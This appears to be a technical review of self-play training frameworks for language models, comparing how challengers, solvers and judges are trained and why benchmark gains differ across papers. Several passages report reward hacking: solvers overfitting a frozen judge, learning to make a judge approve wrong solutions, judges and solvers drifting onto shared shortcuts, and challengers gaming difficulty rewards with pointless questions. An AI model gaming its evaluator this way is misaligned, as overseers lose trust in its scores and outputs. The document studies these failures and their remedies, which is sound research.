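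Suppose the answers to one task score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the answers to another all score 0.5. Both tasks average 0.5, so SCOPE's filter would accept either. J-Zero's filter prefers the first because its scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, while the second's have a standard deviation of 0. Only the first task has the differences in score that GRPO needs to train the solver. If a task is impossible and every answer scores near 0, the scores also have almost no spread, so the solver rarely trains on it.

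The spread is still not quite a fair measure across subjects, because J-Zero maps the reward model's raw scores into the range from 0 to 1 before comparing them. Raw scores of 0 and 1 become 0.50 and 0.73, while 5 and 6 become 0.993 and 0.998. A subject where the reward model gives every answer a high raw score will therefore have a small spread, as if the solver had nothing to learn from it.

### How J-Zero trains its judge

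J-Zero trains its judge on pairs of answers where the better answer should be clear from how the models produced them, because a judge trained on its own scores would only confirm its existing preferences.

In the first kind of pair, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver trains to answer well. In the second kind, the challenger splits a task into three to five simpler parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer to the whole task. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds, with the standard preference formula for reward models.

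The researchers checked these labels with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. It agreed with 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger labels in the first iteration and about 66% later, as the tasks grew harder. Opus preferred the combined answers in only 21.1% of pairs in the first iteration and in fewer than half until the fourth, but later in 70% to 80%. The solver apparently had to become reliable on the parts before splitting a task helped.

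*J-Zero* presents the two kinds of pair as complementary because one is reliable early and the other late. But the judge trains on both from the start, so only about 55% of its labels were right in the first iteration, barely better than chance. An obvious remedy would be to introduce the combined answers in the fourth iteration, but the researchers did not test this. Both kinds still improved the final score, which fell by 1.6 points without the combined answers and by 1.0 without the other kind.

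### Results for J-Zero

The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and three open-ended ones. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned.

| Model | Benchmarks | Before | R-Zero | G-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Checkable | 44.9 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended | 9.6 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
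| Qwen3-8B-Base | Checkable | 50.7 | 55.0 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Open-ended | 13.2 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Checkable | 44.1 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Open-ended | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 |

J-Zero kept improving through all ten iterations on Qwen3-4B-Base, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second. It also beat R-Zero on checkable questions, where R-Zero's vote should work best. The researchers chose each method's final checkpoint by its scores on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of every trained model, but J-Zero's lead on the Qwen models is too large for that to explain.

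The Llama result is the most doubtful. *J-Zero* treats it as evidence that the method carries over to other models, but the open-ended gain is 0.3 points. About two thirds of the open-ended gain on the Qwen models came from AlpacaEval, which covers ordinary user requests. A base model has not yet learned to answer these as an assistant should, and the Skywork judge already scores that style higher. Much of what the Qwen models learned from J-Zero may therefore be what Llama had already learned from instruction training. SCOPE improved instruction-trained models by 5 to 10 points, although on different benchmarks and with a search engine.

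### What a frozen judge and a changing judge drift towards

With a frozen judge, the solver learns to write answers that score well with that particular judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the same answers. Both scores rose until about step 240. Then the stronger judge's score fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers became uniform and followed templates.

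Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always works. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4 to 57.4. SCOPE may already have some of this protection, because its solver gets new tasks with new rubrics in every iteration. Its solver also probably trains for too few steps (60) to reach the decline.

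J-Zero attributes the plateau in its frozen-judge run to the solver reaching the limit of what the judge can tell apart. But with a smaller frozen judge of 3 billion parameters, the 4B model scored 19.6 on the open-ended benchmarks, against 16.4 with the larger one. If the judge's ability set the limit, the larger judge should have led to the higher score. Training the judge raised the overall score by 3.1 points with the larger judge and 1.7 with the smaller, so the benefit looks real even if the explanation is incomplete.

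A judge that changes can drift along with the solver. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that when the judge in a framework called SPELL was trained only on its own majority votes, its errors built up until it marked every answer correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more general risk. If a judge and a solver adapt to each other without outside evidence, they can settle on shared shortcuts.

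J-Zero's labels depend indirectly on the judge's earlier scores, though not on its current ones. Its pairs rank the solver above the challenger because the solver has trained to raise those earlier scores. If the solver had learned to answer everything in Python, as happened in Language Self-Play, these pairs would teach the judge to prefer Python. EvoLM has a similar weakness, because some of its pairs assume that a later version of the solver always answers better than an earlier one.

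J-Zero's ten iterations show no sign of such drift. On RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.0. The largest gain, from 85.1 to 89.9, came on pairs in which the better answer is the plainer one, which suggests that the judge became less influenced by style.

For longer runs, a small amount of outside evidence seems to be the best protection. SPELL compares the judge's verdicts with rule-checked results on questions that have definite answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a mathematics reward model at every step, using pairs made of a solution that a program has accepted and a deliberately spoiled copy of it. In a test, the program was right about 345 of the 360 answers it accepted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the solver eventually learned to make the judge approve wrong solutions, and its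 accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. J-Zero doesn't use known answers, but it could easily add some, since its challenger's instructions already allow about one task in six to be a reasoning, mathematics or logic problem.

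## The frameworks compared by domain, answer check and measured gain

The frameworks' answer checks range from running a program to asking a judge model for a score. The table lists the nine main frameworks, starting roughly with those whose checks depend least on a model's judgement. The outside data column excludes text that each starting model had already been trained on.

| Framework | Domain | Source of the reference answer | What could make it wrong | One model or two | Outside data | Largest model trained |
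|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Short Python programs | Python runs the program | Output that changes between runs | One | One example program | 14B |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Repairs to real software | The project's existing tests | Mistakes or gaps in the tests, or the challenger's test script | One | Software projects with tests | 32B |
| Search Self-play | Facts that a search can find | A stored list, before the question exists | The challenger, if its question has a second answer | One | 50,000 answers from public datasets, and Wikipedia | 32B |
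| SPICE | Any subject with short answers | The challenger extracts it from a passage | The challenger or the passage | One | 20,000 web documents | 8B |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Arithmetic, algebra, simple programming | The solver's vote, or the challenger's tests for code | An error common to the solver's answers, or a wrong test | One | None | 8B (code only) |
| R-Zero | Competition mathematics | The solver's vote | An error common to the solver's answers | Two | None | 8B |
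| SCOPE | Long questions, summaries, plans, essays | None: a judge grades against its own rubric | The judge | Two, and a fixed judge | Wikipedia | 8B |
| J-Zero | Open-ended requests and some reasoning | None: a reward model gives a score | The reward model | Two, and a judge that also trains | Preference data behind the judge | 8B |
| Language Self-Play | User instructions | None: a reward model gives a score | The reward model | One | Preference data behind the reward model | 3B |

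Kwan and colleagues sort earlier frameworks by how each one rewards the solver. They class R-Zero, SPICE and the search agent Dr. Zero as "rule match" because all three use a program to compare two short answers, the solver's and a reference. The comparison itself is reliable, but the frameworks differ in where the reference answer comes from.

### Strong checks and narrow domains

Python's output is correct by definition, but only for questions that a program can settle. Self-play SWE-RL checks answers almost as reliably with existing tests, which limit it to software that people have already written and tested. Voting doesn't require a program, but it does require short answers that a computer can compare and a solver that gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. The two frameworks that rely on votes therefore use only mathematics questions.

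Training on documents weakens this link between the strength of the answer check and the breadth of domains. A passage can be about medicine or history, and the answer comes from its author instead of the solver. But a model still has to find that answer in the text, and SPICE has no step to confirm that it found the right one. Search Self-play fixes the answer first, which moves the risk of error to the question. Judges and reward models extend training to essays and plans, where the check is a model's judgment. Yang, Fu and colleagues make the general point that feedback is easier to exploit and more prone to shared errors when it depends less on independent evidence.

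Frameworks with broader questions also tend to need more outside data. Absolute Zero, Self-Questioning Language Models and R-Zero use almost none, and their questions cover only code and mathematics. The broader frameworks all use material that people made, such as documents, lists of answers or preference labels. No framework in the table combines a firm check, a broad domain and no outside data.

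Training on a narrow set of questions can still improve a model in other domains. Absolute Zero trained the plain 7B model only on programs and raised its mathematics score by 10.9 points. J-Zero's reward model cannot verify answers, but J-Zero beat R-Zero on questions with checkable answers.

It is still unclear whether one model should be both challenger and solver. R-Zero did better with two models, and *SPADE* reports the same for Tool-R0, a framework that trains models to use tools. D$^2$Evo, which has a stronger model check its labels, did better with one.

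### What training the challenger adds

Training a challenger takes a lot of computation because each question needs several attempts to measure its difficulty. Several groups therefore also trained a solver on questions from a challenger that was not trained on its own rewards. The table lists these controls. Scores are percentages or benchmark averages, and ± marks the standard deviation over three runs.

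| Framework | Test | Before | Challenger not trained | Challenger trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Code and mathematics, 7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 1.4 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Multiplication, 3B | 79.1 | 93.4 ± 2.5 | 94.8 ± 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Linear equations, 3B | 44.0 | 56.3 ± 2.3 | 60.0 ± 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Codeforces, 3B | 32.0 | 34.3 ± 2.2 | 39.1 ± 1.9 | 4.8 |
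| R-Zero | Mathematics, 4B | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 | 4.92 |
| R-Zero | Mathematics, 8B | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 | 1.62 |
| R-Few | Mathematics, 8B | 63.3 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| R-Few | General reasoning, 8B | 33.1 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 1.5 |
| Search Self-play | Search questions, 7B | 41.5 | 44.2 | 49.5 | 5.3 |
| CasePlay | Medicine and science, 8B | 63.1 | 63.2 | 66.2 | 3.0 |
| SCOPE | Open-ended tasks, 8B | 37.7 | 40.5 | 43.1 | 2.6 |

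SCOPE's control differs slightly because its challenger trained for one iteration and then stayed fixed. For R-Few, Yu and colleagues report smaller drops in their text (1.9 and 1.0 points) than in their table. The figures here come from the table.

The solver gains more with a trained challenger in every row, but an untrained challenger often produces most of that gain. It produces about 80% of the gain for Absolute Zero, 91% for multiplication and 68% for R-Zero at 8B, but only a third for R-Zero at 4B and almost none for CasePlay.

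Chen and colleagues report a spread for both versions, so their gaps are the easiest to judge. The 1.4-point gap on multiplication is smaller than the untrained version's spread, so it could be chance. The gaps on linear equations and Codeforces, about four and six test questions respectively, are 2.6 and 2.9 times their standard errors, which is borderline with only three runs of each version.

Those gaps also depend on how often the challenger is updated. Chen and colleagues tried updating it after every step, every five steps and every ten, and chose five. On linear equations, the other two schedules did worse than never updating the challenger (55.6 and 54.6, against 56.3). On Codeforces, updating every ten steps also did worse (32.4 against 34.3). Averaged over the three schedules, training the challenger adds 1.1 points on multiplication, 0.4 on linear equations and 2.0 on Codeforces,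 and I would not rely much on any of these gains.

Huang and colleagues ran each setting once, but they give different scores for the same trained 4B model (49.07 to 49.93), which are a rough measure of the noise. The trained challenger's 4.9-point lead at 4B is far larger than those differences, while its 1.6-point lead at 8B is not clearly so. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the trained challenger also led on both OctoThinker models, and on general reasoning for all four models, by 1.1 to 3.2 points.

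Absolute Zero's 1.4 points equal about five more correct answers on the two AIME tests, and the paper gives no repeated runs, so chance could explain them. The gap may also be small because one model plays both roles, as in Self-Questioning Language Models, so every update to the solver also changes the challenger, even in the control. That control therefore measures the value of the challenger's reward. R-Zero's control uses a separate, untrained challenger that never changes, so it measures the value of letting the challenger change at all.

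SCOPE compares a challenger that keeps training with a control in which the challenger is fixed. Both versions of the 8B model scored 39.7 on the benchmarks after the first iteration. The solver's average grade on new tasks stayed close to the target of 0.5 when the challenger kept training (0.53, 0.50 and 0.48 over the three iterations), but reached 0.71 by the third iteration when the challenger was fixed, because the tasks had become too easy. The version with the trained challenger led on the benchmarks by 2.0 points after the second iteration and 2.6 after the third. Short experiments may therefore underestimate the benefit of training the challenger.

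Liu and colleagues ran two such controls for SPICE. When SPICE's own challenger was left untrained, the solver improved more slowly, though they show this only as a curve. With a fixed 32B challenger, the 4B solver scored 43.0, compared with 44.9 under full SPICE. This is a demanding comparison because the larger model should write better questions, but the two challengers differ in size as well as training. The paper gives two scores for full SPICE on this model, 43.9 and 44.9, and the 1.9-point gap is about twice the difference between them. On the other three models, the gap is 3.1 to 4.2 points.

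The quality of a fixed challenger also depends on the model it starts from. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels*, a 2026 paper, the solver still gained 11.9 points on seven search benchmarks when trained with a frozen 7B challenger. A frozen 3B challenger wrote poor tasks that passed the framework's light checks, and the solver could get worse.

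*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also reports lower scores with a frozen challenger, across models and benchmarks. Its solver trains against the challenger's own answers, which Chen and colleagues do not trust. The paper supports this choice with a test in which random rewards reduced a 1.7B model's mathematics accuracy almost to zero. The test shows that the challenger's answers work better than random rewards, but not whether they work better than a vote.

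### Why the headline gains cannot be ranked

In R-Zero's paper, Qwen3-4B-Base solves 87.79% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any self-play. In SPICE's paper, the same model solves 72.6%, which is also the starting score in Yu and colleagues' paper. After R-Zero training, the model scores 92.12% in R-Zero's paper and 90.5% in SPICE's, so the same method gains about 4 points in one and 18 in the other. The model probably could already solve most of these problems before training and lost credit in SPICE's evaluation, perhaps because of how it laid out its answers.

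This benchmark alone accounts for more than half of R-Zero's mathematics gain in SPICE's paper. On the other six mathematics benchmarks, the starting model averages 35.0 in both papers, but R-Zero reaches 42.9 in its own paper and 37.5 in SPICE's rerun. The gains are 7.9 and 2.5 points, respectively.

Other groups have run R-Zero on the same model, mostly to compare it with frameworks of their own:

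| Who ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base | Benchmarks in the average | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 7, mathematics | 42.6 | 49.9 | 7.4 |
| *WIST* | 11, mixed | 33.3 | 40.6 | 7.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | 9, mixed | 41.9 | 48.2 | 6.3 |
| *Learning What to Practice* | 9, mixed | 41.8 | 47.9 | 6.1 |
| *J-Zero* | 11, checkable answers | 44.9 | 49.6 | 4.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 11, mixed | 35.8 | 39.5 | 3.7 |
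| *D$^2$Evo* | 7, mathematics | 43.9 | 47.2 | 3.3 |

The gain ranges from 3.3 to 7.4 points, and that spread is larger than most of the gaps between frameworks. The ranking can also reverse between papers. R-Zero beats Absolute Zero by 3.5 points in mathematics on this model in R-Zero's paper, but trails it by 1.3 points on the same seven benchmarks in SPICE's paper. Absolute Zero averages 46.4 in both papers, while R-Zero averages 49.9 in its own paper and 45.0 in SPICE's.

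A rerun may not reproduce the original method exactly. Liu and colleagues, who used R-Zero's public code, list a penalty of −1 for invalid questions from its challenger, whereas Huang and colleagues describe a reward of 0. The code may differ from the paper. Reruns by groups without a rival framework tend to be small. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) used Absolute Zero's code but trained only coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters because computing resources were limited.

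The choice of benchmarks also changes the averages. SPICE's 4B model averages 44.9 in its own paper and 51.4 in the one by Yu and colleagues, who used the same scores but left out the two AIME tests, on which small models do badly. Some tests are also small. One question is worth 3.3 points on a 30-question AIME test and about 0.8 on the 123 Codeforces problems. Huang and colleagues average 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC question, which makes one trained model's score more stable but doesn't show what a second training run would have scored.

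Repeating a training run can give quite a different result. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers to existing problems, without a challenger. It tested each method with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. With majority voting, accuracy rose by 4.0 points in one run and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two. With STaR, which trains on the model's solutions that reach the correct answer, accuracy rose by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. Three seeds are few, but a single run with voting could have shown either a gain or a loss. R-Zero also relies on votes, and its main results come from single runs.

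### How long the gains lasted

The solver behind R-Zero's main results trained for 45 steps, compared with 60 in SCOPE, 100 in both Self-Questioning Language Models and R-Few, 150 in Self-play SWE-RL and 640 in SPICE. The steps also differ in size. Assuming full batches, R-Zero's solver learned from about 29,000 of its own answers, R-Few's from about 410,000 and SPICE's from about 655,000. Comparing gains per step or per iteration across papers therefore means little.

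Even for R-Zero alone, the groups disagree about when the gains stop. Its 4B model peaked after the third iteration in the R-Zero paper, after the second in *J-Zero* and after the first in *D$^2$Evo*. Liu and colleagues saw R-Zero decline only after five iterations. They reported its best result, which favors a method that later gets worse.

Some of the other frameworks show no decline, but their training stopped at different points. After 200 steps, Absolute Zero's 7B and 14B models were still improving, while its 3B model had levelled off. SCOPE was still improving in the last of its six iterations, by 0.4 points. J-Zero improved through all ten iterations, by 9.5 points on checkable questions and 11.2 on open-ended ones. Chen and colleagues report each run's best score within 100 steps, so their results don't show whether the gains lasted.

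### Why the gains stop

The evidence from R-Zero suggests that wrong labels are not the only explanation. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes the problem to the challenger's reward. Most frameworks score a question mainly by the solver's pass rate, so the challenger can reach the right difficulty with ugly or pointless questions, and question quality falls during training. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-play stalls because it runs out of new information the solver can learn, and that optimising the reward better would not help.

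R-Few and D$^2$Evo fit both accounts, since they feed real problems to the challenger and kept improving for longer than R-Zero. J-Zero is harder to reconcile with them because it improved for ten iterations without documents or example problems. Its judge trained on new comparisons in every iteration, which may have helped sustain the improvement, as fresh text does in other frameworks.

With the filter on invalid questions in place, the solver in the experiments by Pu and colleagues kept most of its gain when agreement among its answers replaced Python's output as the reward. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises these experiments as showing that collapse is the default when either the filter or the reward fails, but the reward mattered less than the filter.

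Improving only one side of the check can make training worse. Pu and colleagues also found that when the solver's reward came from agreement, a challenger with access to the true answers brought on collapse faster than one without it. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Agreement is easiest on ambiguous questions, so once the solver has settled on a wrong answer, bad questions can earn it more reward than good ones. A challenger that knows the true answers can also find the questions the solver gets wrong, and rewarding agreement probably does the most damage on those questions.

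*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* proposes fixing a set of hard problems at the start and counting how many the system can eventually solve, which would make such comparisons easier. If a method stalled, the count would stop rising, whatever the starting model scored on GSM8K.
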